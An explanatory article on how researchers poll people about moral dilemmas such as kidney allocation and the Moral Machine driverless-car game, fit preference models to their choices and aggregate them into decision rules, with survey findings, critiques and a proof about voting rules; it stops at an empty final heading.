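# Training AI on Votes About Moral Dilemmas: How Moral Preferences Are Collected, Combined and Applied

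## What polling people on dilemmas is meant to achieve

Moral preference elicitation is a group of methods for giving an automated system a rule to follow where people disagree about what is right. Researchers show people hypothetical dilemmas, record their choices, fit a statistical model to each person's choices and combine the models into a rule. The system then applies the rule to cases no respondent saw. Computer scientists have worked on versions for self-driving cars, kidney transplants and the delivery of donated food. The voting methods come from computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

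In this literature, a moral preference is the choice or ranking a person gives when asked about the options in a moral dilemma. Elicitation means getting people to state such preferences. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish moral preferences, which concern the right thing to do when an action could seriously harm other people, from the self-interested preferences that market researchers study.

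### One kidney, two patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people they had recruited online which of two patients who needed a kidney should get the only one available.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work expected afterwards | 10 | 30 |
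| Weight | normal | overweight |

The researchers picked these values so that respondents would disagree, and they did: about 63% of the answers favoured A and 37% favoured B.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for turning answers like these into a machine's decision. Its example is a car whose brakes have failed. The car can hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill a man and his dog who are crossing on a red light. The method has four steps, which are the same for the kidney case.

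Polling starts with pairwise comparisons, in which a voter sees two options and chooses the better one. Each option is a list of features, which are recorded properties such as the years a patient has waited. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen comparisons per voter. Some studies draw the pairs at random. Others use active learning, in which a program uses the voter's answers so far to pick the next pair that should reveal most about their preferences.

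Next, a program learns a model of each voter. The usual model is a preference vector, a list with one weight per feature. To score a patient, the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. One invented voter gives 0.10 points for each year of life gained, 0.30 for each dependent, 0.20 for each year of waiting, 0.01 for each hour of work and nothing for body weight. Patient A scores 4.2 and patient B 4.0. A second invented voter cares mostly about waiting time, giving 0.50 for each year of it, 0.05 for each year of life, 0.10 for each dependent and 0.02 for each hour of work. With those weights, A scores 4.15 and B 5.2.

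Using scores of this kind does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the view that only consequences count. Keswani and colleagues point out that a voter can weigh a patient's past misbehaviour just as easily as years of life.

People do not answer like calculators, so the model needs room for inconsistency. A random utility model supplies it by adding random noise to each option's score and assuming that the person picks whichever option comes out higher. With one common choice of noise this gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

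P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it moves closer to 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows. The first invented voter, with a gap of 0.2, would choose A about 55% of the time. The second would choose B about 74% of the time. In practice, only the answers are known, so the program searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

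*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) writes the same formula as p_A / (p_A + p_B), where each p is a positive number whose logarithm is the score. In its example, 100 respondents compare each pair of three patients. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The fitted values for a, b and c are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The match is close but not exact because two free numbers must fit three observed fractions.

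These probabilities measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much more they think is at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

### Combining the models and applying the result

Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one decision or rule. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing it. Developers of language models usually pool everyone's raw comparisons and fit a single model to them. In "virtual democracy", each person gets their own model, the models vote on every new case, and a voting rule picks the winner. The third approach merges the individual models into one, usually by averaging their weights.

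Letting each person's model vote and averaging the models' weights can give different results, even in a simple example. Suppose three people vote on the kidney, two with the first set of invented weights and one with the second. If their models vote, A wins by two to one. If the program averages their weights, A scores about 4.18 and B scores 4.4, so B gets the kidney. The lone voter gets her way because she strongly prefers B, while the other two only slightly prefer A. In models of this type, people who answer consistently also tend to have larger weights, so they affect the average more than people who waver. Whether they should is a moral question, and whoever chooses the method decides it, perhaps without noticing.

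A voting rule picks a winner from many voters' rankings. A simple majority is enough when there are two options, but when there are more, researchers in this field often use the Borda count. If there are m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the highest total wins. Unlike a count of first choices, the Borda count uses each voter's full ranking.

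Removing losing options can also change the winner under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. This matters for a machine that faces a different set of options each time. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one voter from each half, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. If u and v, which nobody ranked first, are removed, y gets 3 points and x gets 2, so y wins even though no voter's preferences have changed. Noothigattu and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid such reversals.

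The last step is to turn the result into a policy, the rule by which a system chooses an action in each case. A self-driving car has only a split second to decide, too little time to consult millions of voter models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters' weights in advance and have the car pick the option with the best score. They limit this method to emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle what to do. Freedman and colleagues used their respondents' judgements even more narrowly, only to break ties between plans that would save the same number of kidney patients.

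### Where the idea came from

Two short position papers proposed voting as a tool for machine ethics. In one of them, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered groups of people and machines that must make decisions together. They wanted to build on social choice theory, which already offered well-studied rules for merging such a group's preferences. They asked, for instance, whether an ethical principle could enter the vote as the preferences of one more "dummy" participant. But they warned that merging preferences alone may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle, and they wanted principles to act as constraints that a majority could not override.

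*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method closer to the one in use now. Researchers would describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collect human judgements about them and train a program to generalise from those judgements. The system would not have to decide who was correct when people disagreed. It could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or combine people's values, perhaps by building a model of each person's values and having the models vote on the options. Noothigattu and colleagues turned that suggestion into a working system, using answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website.

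The basic method has changed little since. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) still describes pairwise comparisons, followed by a Bradley-Terry-type model, as the standard way to learn how people want a decision rule to work.

### The case its proponents make

The alternative to asking people is to program a moral theory, but there is no agreement on which one. Greene and colleagues found problems with each of the main candidates: rules about duties are easy to implement but rigid, weighing consequences requires calculations that may go wrong, and virtue is opaque and hard to teach. A machine can't follow even a rule like "don't kill" until it has a way to determine which movements would amount to killing.

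Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, add that moral theories give bad results when a computer applies them literally. Killing everyone now might be the surest way to minimise long-term suffering. An absolute ban on lying forbids a lie that would save a friend from an assassin. Lists of duties that can override one another avoid such results, but a computer has no way to tell when one duty overrides another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's main objection is that somebody has to choose the principles, and the choice is hard to justify to people who hold different ones. A poll seems to avoid this problem because respondents can hold any moral theory or none.

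Polling only partly avoids this, because someone still decides which features the respondents see and how to count their answers. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the features involve such a choice, and call them a minimal theory. They chose the features by asking people what ought to matter.

Meanwhile, these decisions still have to be made. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are on the list for a kidney, and when one becomes available, a doctor or a hospital often has to choose between patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. after a fatal car crash and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the donor's kidney. He was groggy, he couldn't check the charts, and he presumably liked some patients better than others. Freedman and colleagues list further reasons to hand a moral decision to a computer.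 The decision may have to be made faster than any human could make it, it may be one of millions that are trivial individually but serious in total, such as which advertisement to show, or it may involve a computation beyond human ability. Kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another, require such computation. The algorithms that run these exchanges already use weights that favour some patients over others, and according to Freedman and colleagues a committee often sets them ad hoc. Using a survey to set the weights seems to me to require no grand claim about moral truth, because the survey only has to improve on the committee.

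In the most ambitious argument for polling, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a system built on many people's views could turn out morally better than any one of them, because individual mistakes cancel out. Averaging can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it won't remove a prejudice that most respondents share. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions so that the program could not learn to use it, but they acknowledged that subtler biases might get through. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg aim higher, at predicting what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. A poll records only what people actually say, so this approach also needs a way to correct their answers.

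The same authors also give a democratic reason. The public pays for public hospitals, so it has some right to see its values represented there, and it may have valid concerns that the experts lack.

### What has to be true for it to work

The argument from survey answers to a machine's policy rests on assumptions about the respondents, the models and the vote.

- The answers express considered views. In the kidney case above, the median answer took seven seconds. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors to a website may know little about the dilemmas or hurry through them, and they expect much of this noise to cancel out. A forced choice also hides real conflict. Someone who has to pick between her mother and 1,000 other people, in an example from Flanigan and Si, may have no settled answer to give.
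- The answers are stable. Most surveys put their questions to each person once. If a doctor favours equal shares for all hospitals on one day and the greatest number of treated patients on the next, Boerstler and colleagues observe, nobody can tell which policy she prefers.
- The features and the model fit the way people judge. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, note that the standard models add up weighted features, whereas a person may reason by rules of thumb or cut-off points. Some wishes do not concern single cases at all, such as the wish that a rule should not harm one group far more often than others.
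- The combination is fair. Baharav and colleagues show that when two groups of voters want opposite things, averaging their weights can produce a rule that sides with the majority every time.
- Hypothetical answers carry over to real cases. Respondents choose between two fictional patients, but a transplant system manages a whole waiting list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that such questions confuse means with ends, and that researchers should ask people what they want the system as a whole to achieve.
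- A vote has authority. Even a perfect forecast of what people would choose leaves open why a hospital or a carmaker should act on it, and whose votes should count: those of paid survey workers, or those of the patients, donors and surgeons who have to live with the result.

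## What large surveys of driving dilemmas found

Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from 1.3 million people who had played an online game called the Moral Machine. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and their partners opened the game in June 2016. Players see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and decide who should die. They can share a summary of their choices with friends, and the site went viral. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. About 2.3 million people had taken part.

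Iyad Rahwan, a leader of the team, said in MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* that the team wanted to involve the public in the discussion and find out which factors people think should guide self-driving cars. The team did not offer the results as a finished rule and warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what a society prefers.

### How the game worked

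*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human respondents, reproduces one of the dilemmas. If the car stays on course, it kills three pedestrians: a woman, a boy and a girl. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its three passengers: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. The player clicks on one of the two outcomes and has no option to answer "neither" or "it shouldn't matter".

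A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random. The other twelve cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, younger people against older, fit people against large, high status against low, and women against men. In every dilemma, the software also randomly sets which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These three settings and the six contrasts make nine factors. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, which include doctors, criminals, babies in strollers, dogs and cats. About 26 million different dilemmas are possible, so a player is very unlikely to meet the same one twice.

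Some of the contrasts are narrower than their names suggest. "More lives against fewer" always compares a group with an identical group that has one to four extra members, so it never required respondents to sacrifice one kind of person to save more of another. For social status, Awad and colleagues counted only dilemmas between homeless people and executives. The age contrast is broader than it sounds, because it compares children with adults and adults with the elderly, as well as children with the elderly.

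### What an effect of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which researchers vary many features at once and work out afterwards how much each one mattered. Their statistic, the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. For age it is:

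effect of age = P(players spare a group | it is the younger one) − P(players spare a group | it is the older one)

The effect for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability that players spared the younger group and the probability that they spared the older one. Players must spare exactly one group in each age dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 0.745 and 0.255. Players therefore saved the younger group about three times in four. The effect for staying on course rather than swerving was 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

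Because the software assigned the features at random, the younger group was no more likely than the older one to be in the car or to be crossing on red, so the difference in how often players spared them comes from age. A few combinations needed special treatment. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so the researchers estimated the effect of obeying the law only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, one crossing legally and one illegally. They also checked whether the effects differed between the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, or with the side of the screen where a group appeared. The differences were small and never reversed a preference.

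An average marginal component effect describes a population, whereas a preference vector describes one person. An effect of 0.49 could arise if everybody saved the younger group three times in four, or if about half the people always saved the younger group and the rest ignored age. If each person's model had a vote, a preference for the young would influence every vote in the first population but only about half the votes in the second. A single session contains only two dilemmas about age, too few to tell whether a player always saves the younger group, usually does, or ignores age.

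The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. Late in the project they added a small number that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, and left them out of the main results. They expected that including these dilemmas with equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. A separate analysis used the random dilemmas, in which a lone character can face almost any group. Replacing an adult with a girl in these dilemmas raised the probability that players spared the character by 0.15. The figure of 0.49 therefore measures how strongly age affects people's choices when the dilemma is about age, and a programmer could not simply use it as the general weight a car should give to youth.

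### Which features moved players most

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people crossing legally, executives over homeless people, the fit over the large, and women over men. The weakest of the nine preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

Of the individual characters, players most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs, and spared only cats less often than criminals. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Noah Goodall, a scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, cited the preference for dogs over criminals as an example of the public suggesting something unethical.

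After a session, players could fill in a questionnaire about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. None of these traits made much difference. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters. An increase of one standard deviation in religiosity was associated with a 0.09 greater inclination to spare humans over pets. No other trait had a larger effect, and none reversed a preference on any of the nine factors, so conservatives and progressives leaned the same way, as did rich and poor. Awad and colleagues concluded that policymakers do not need to worry much about these differences.

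People still disagreed. About a quarter of the choices in the age dilemmas favored the older group, and because the recorded traits had small effects, this disagreement exists within every demographic group rather than between groups. A carmaker could not remove it by selling one setting to religious people and another to everyone else.

### Differences between countries

Countries differed more than demographic groups did. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated the nine effects for each and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles, producing three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The "Southern" cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

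The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern cluster, as was the preference for sparing people of high status. Southern players also had a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. The three clusters differed little in how much weight they gave to crossing legally or to being a pedestrian.

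*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries from the Moral Machine's public results page. The scores range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference among 117 to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
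| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese players' preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. The scale also runs from 0 to 1 no matter how similar the countries' preferences are.

The differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Players from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number and the young, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5. In countries with greater economic inequality, players treated rich and poor characters more unequally (a correlation of 0.41). Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, perhaps because they see the rules broken more often. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know the causes, but they suggest that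 the gap between individualistic and collectivistic cultures could be a serious obstacle to any worldwide rule, because it concerns the two preferences policymakers would most need to consider.

If cars were programmed to follow these averages in each country, they would discriminate most by wealth in the countries where wealth is already most unequal. We cannot tell from the survey whether people there endorse that inequality or are just used to it.

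### Who played

People chose to take part in the Moral Machine after finding the site, so its respondents were not a random sample. Most of those who filled in the questionnaire were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to hundreds of thousands across 130 countries.

Awad and colleagues compared US respondents with census data and found that men and young people were overrepresented. They then reweighted the answers to match the population in age, gender, income and education. Only the effect of being a pedestrian changed direction or rank. This is reassuring, but weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, including whatever made people want to answer these questions.

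Awad and colleagues are also reassured by the correlations between countries. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the more its players' choices differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49), which would be surprising if the answers were noise. But if the game attracted the same sort of person everywhere, every country's figures could be biased in the same direction while comparisons between countries remained accurate. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the ranking of countries than for any one country's figures.

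Researchers have since used the numbers as a standard for machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas of this type and scores each model by the distance between its nine effects and those of the human players. A model with a perfect score would match the average player of the game, who differs from the average person.

### Certain deaths and real shocks

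In the game, the car identifies every character correctly, and the player knows exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. Real cars would more often have to distribute risk. For example, swerving might carry a 10% chance of killing a child, and braking in a straight line a 30% chance of killing an adult. To apply the survey to such a case, a programmer has to assume that people would weight each possible death by its probability, but the researchers did not ask players whether they would. Players might instead refuse to expose a bystander to any new risk, or think that a car should stay in its lane whenever the outcome is uncertain.

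The players also had nothing at stake, and people's views change when they do. Three members of the team, Rahwan, Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff, had earlier questioned nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. According to Scientific American, participants thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. Shariff calls this part of the "social dilemma" of such cars. Both answers were hypothetical, since nobody bought anything, but they show that asking people what a car should do is different from asking which car they want. Moral Machine players answered only the first question.

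Researchers cannot stage fatal crashes to test whether people would act as they say they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer than most to such a test. They brought students into a laboratory one at a time and showed them two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said that they would not press it.

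The students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the group that only read about the mice, those who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation). Among those who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily explain. The ratings did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

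Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Bialek (2019) disputes this, and the data leave room for doubt. Only about 30 students refused to press the button in the real version, so there was little variation to predict, and the two odds ratios differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. On average, the students also thought it slightly more likely than not that no mouse would be hurt, although the results stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who were certain of this.

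Later experiments found a stronger connection between hypothetical answers and real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive real, painful shocks or have a third person receive one instead. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their decisions. The gender of the potential victims had no significant effect, although players of the Moral Machine had favoured women. Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third chose differently the second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. The Moral Machine could not have detected this wish for fairness, because every dilemma introduces new victims. A manufacturer whose cars apply one rule to thousands of accidents would have to take that wish into account.

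Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. He took 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in the old questionnaire were more likely to minimise losses in the new version (one-sided p = 0.003). Losing a dollar is far less serious than dying, but the old answers still had some predictive value after four years, which is more than the mouse experiment would suggest.

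These experiments suggest that a person's hypothetical answers give some indication of what they would do. The answers are less reliable for estimating how many people would act that way, since the share of students who refused to act fell by half when the mice were real. This gap is an error if the surveys are meant to produce a car that behaves as people would. But if the car is meant to behave as people think it should, a calm survey answer may be better evidence than a decision made within 20 seconds.

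### From choices to a rule

While the Moral Machine was collecting answers, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) was drafting rules without a poll. The transport minister had appointed its members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and car industry representatives. They agreed on 20 rules, three of which concern the same kinds of accidents as the game.

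Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, which matches one of the players' strongest preferences. Rule 9 says that programming a car to reduce the number of people injured "may be justifiable", which is more hesitant than the players were. It also strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with another of the players' strongest preferences, sparing the young. Awad and colleagues do not say that the commission should give way, but they warn that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

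If Rule 8 is right, better survey data would not help much in programming cars for these dilemmas. According to the commission, a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation and cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. German law treats a driver who kills one person to save several as acting unlawfully but not necessarily as culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission did not think such judgements could readily be turned into instructions written in advance.

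Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine could not show whether people really want cars to distinguish by age, because players had no way to say that a feature should not count. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program self-driving cars. One group had to choose, for instance, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. Their answers closely matched the pattern in the Moral Machine, in effect replicating it with a different sample and a simpler method. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

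Most people chose the third option, equal treatment, when it was offered. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those with the third option wanted the car to treat both equally. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer, out of eight in total. This is close to the German commission's position that cars should ignore people's personal characteristics but could perhaps consider how many people are at risk.

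More people may have chosen the third option because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 participants were asked which car they would rather allow on the road, and 89.9% preferred one that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considers age, gender and status.

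Awad and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray (2020), concede that players could not directly state a preference for equality. But they object that the new questions are also sensitive to wording. They argue that fewer people would pick the third option if it were described, just as accurately, as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. Even the more neutral wording of the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

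They also had their own unpublished data. After a session, players could adjust a slider for each of nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course. It was not the most common position for age, species, the number of lives or obeying the law, where the strong preferences from the game persisted. The only clear contradiction was on social status, where players had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

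The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each slider started at the software's estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices the player had just made, and people tend to stay near a starting position. Nothing on the screen indicated that the midpoint meant equality. Still, the reply shows that support for equality depends on how the question is asked, and the two teams' results for age still differ widely.

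Suppose that 80% of the Moral Machine's players also believed that a car should ignore age, and that the other 20% saved the younger group every time. That 80% would still have had to save the younger group about 68% of the time to produce the overall effect of 0.49. People who reject a rule in principle may follow it case by case, or the people who play such games may differ from those who answer paid surveys. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

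The answer is clearer for status, because the same players gave both responses. Their choices showed a bias that they did not want a car to share. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that players "would likely be unhappy if this bias was actually acted upon". A program trained only on the dilemmas would have learned the bias, with no way to discover that players objected to it.

Bigman and Gray make the same point using race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the game had made players choose between black and white pedestrians, the average marginal component effect of race might well have differed from zero, and with millions of answers the researchers could have measured it very precisely. Such an effect would have shown that race influenced players' choices, but not that players wanted cars on the road that discriminate by race. The only way to learn whether they want that is to ask them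 about the rule itself.

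## How votes become a decision rule

Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision rule from voters' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas, without asking the voters about rules. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of 14 each. Their program learns a set of weights for each voter, averages the sets and uses the average to choose among the options in any new dilemma.

In a simple invented example, a car can spare either three jaywalkers (option a) or one pedestrian who is crossing legally (option b). If the only features are the number of people spared and whether they are crossing legally (1 if so, 0 if not), a is (3, 0) and b is (1, 1).

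### Learning one voter's weights

Each option in the real data has 23 features. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as girls, female doctors or dogs. One records whether the group is inside the car, another whether it is crossing legally, and the last is the total number of characters. Each voter gets a preference vector β, and an option's score is β·x, where x is the vector of its features.

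To connect scores with answers, Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a random utility model that goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model the noisy score, called the utility, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the option's score, with a variance of one half. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so the probability that the voter picks X over Z is

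P(X over Z) = Φ(β·(X − Z))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. A gap of 1 between the scores gives a probability of 0.84 and a gap of 2 gives 0.98. The Bradley-Terry formula would give 0.73 and 0.88 for the same gaps, but the two curves have nearly the same shape, and rescaling the weights removes most of the difference.

To find the weights that best fit the voter's answers, the program maximises the log-likelihood:

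L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(X − Z))

The sum runs over all of the voter's comparisons, where X is the option the voter chose and Z is the one the voter rejected. Suppose a voter chose the lawful pedestrian over the three jaywalkers. With weights of 0.5 for number and 2 for legality, the pedestrian scores 2.5 and the jaywalkers score 1.5, so this answer has a probability of 0.84, and its logarithm is −0.17. With weights of 2 for number and 1 for legality, the pedestrian scores 3 and the jaywalkers score 6, so the probability falls to about 0.001 and its logarithm to −6.6. The first set of weights therefore fits this answer far better.

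The log-likelihood is concave, so a program that keeps increasing it cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the highest one, wherever it starts. This makes it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models.

### Averaging the voters

Noothigattu and colleagues replace the voters' individual models in advance with a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, so that the car can decide in time. The single model's weights, written β̄, are the plain average of all the voters' weights.

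Ideally, the single model would reproduce the mean profile, which is the share of the electorate that the individual models expect to hold each possible ranking of the options. The researchers found no straightforward way to compute the weights that would do this, so they matched utilities instead. For each option, they averaged all the voters' utilities and looked for the single model whose utility came closest to that average. They measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

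The proof that averaging is the best choice takes a few lines. Each of the N voters' utilities for option x is normal, so their average is normal too. Its centre is β̄·x and its variance is 1/(2N). A candidate model with weights β has a utility centred on β·x with variance 1/2. Writing out the divergence between the two gives

KL = constant + (β̄·x − β·x)²

where the constant does not depend on β. The square is never negative, and it is zero when β equals β̄, whatever the option x may be. The average weights are therefore optimal for every option at once.

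The proof is sound, but it concerns each option's utility separately, whereas an election depends on how each voter compares the options. The single model also does not reflect how much the voters disagreed, because its variance is one half by assumption, whether they were unanimous or evenly split.

### Why nearly every voting rule gives the same answer

In an emergency, the car computes β̄·x for each option and picks the highest. The averaged model is noisy, so it gives every possible ranking of the options some probability, and Noothigattu and colleagues treat that probability as the share of an electorate that holds the ranking. A voting rule could then pick the winner, but applying one directly would be slow, since ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Someone would also first have to choose among many voting rules that often pick different winners. Their main theorem removes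 both problems.

The theorem relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Option x swap-dominates option y if every ranking that puts x above y is at least as common as the same ranking with x and y exchanged. In this invented electorate, x swap-dominates y because the share on the left is larger in every row:

| Ranking with x above y | Share | Same ranking, x and y exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
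| x, y, z | 30% | y, x, z | 20% |
| x, z, y | 25% | y, z, x | 10% |
| z, x, y | 10% | z, y, x | 5% |

This is much stricter than a majority for x over y, which only requires the left column to have the larger total.

The theorem states that if the votes come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest score in that model wins or ties for first under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which vote, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in some of the rankings cannot make it lose or make a losing option win. The Borda count meets these conditions, as do plurality, which counts first places, and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins.

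For the proof, suppose x has a higher score than y. The bell curves for their utilities have the same width, so given any two different utilities, x is more likely to have the higher one and y the lower one than the other way round. Adding up all the utilities that lead to a given ranking shows that a ranking with x above y is at least as probable as the same ranking with x and y swapped, which means that x swap-dominates y.

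Next, suppose that a rule picks y and rejects x although x swap-dominates y, as in the table. The ranking x, y, z has 10 percentage points more support than the same ranking with x and y swapped. In those surplus votes, we raise y to just below x, then lower x to y's old position. We do the same with the surplus of 15 points in the second row and 5 in the third. Each step raises the winner, y, or lowers the loser, x, so x still loses under a monotonic rule. But the electorate is now the original one with the names x and y exchanged, so a neutral rule that picked y before must now pick x, which contradicts x losing.

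The scores rank all the options, so the top-scoring option swap-dominates all the others. A voting rule that rejected it would have to reject every other option too, which is impossible because a voting rule must select at least one option.

For the same reason, the reversals that can occur under the Borda count when losing options drop out cannot occur if the votes come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model. The Borda count then always picks the option with the highest score in the model, and removing other options does not change that score. In the earlier example of a reversal, half the voters ranked x first and half ranked y first. Neither option swap-dominates the other there, and no single Thurstone-Mosteller model could have produced those votes.

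Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theorem to weaker kinds of dominance, including the preference of a simple majority. With arbitrary votes, several well-known rules can pick one option when a majority prefers another, partly because majority preferences can be circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. If the votes come from a model under which majority preferences always form a consistent order, the conflict disappears and many rules pick the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues consider this useful in practice because a designer who has to defend a decision can appeal to the merits of all these rules.

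### When the average overrules the majority

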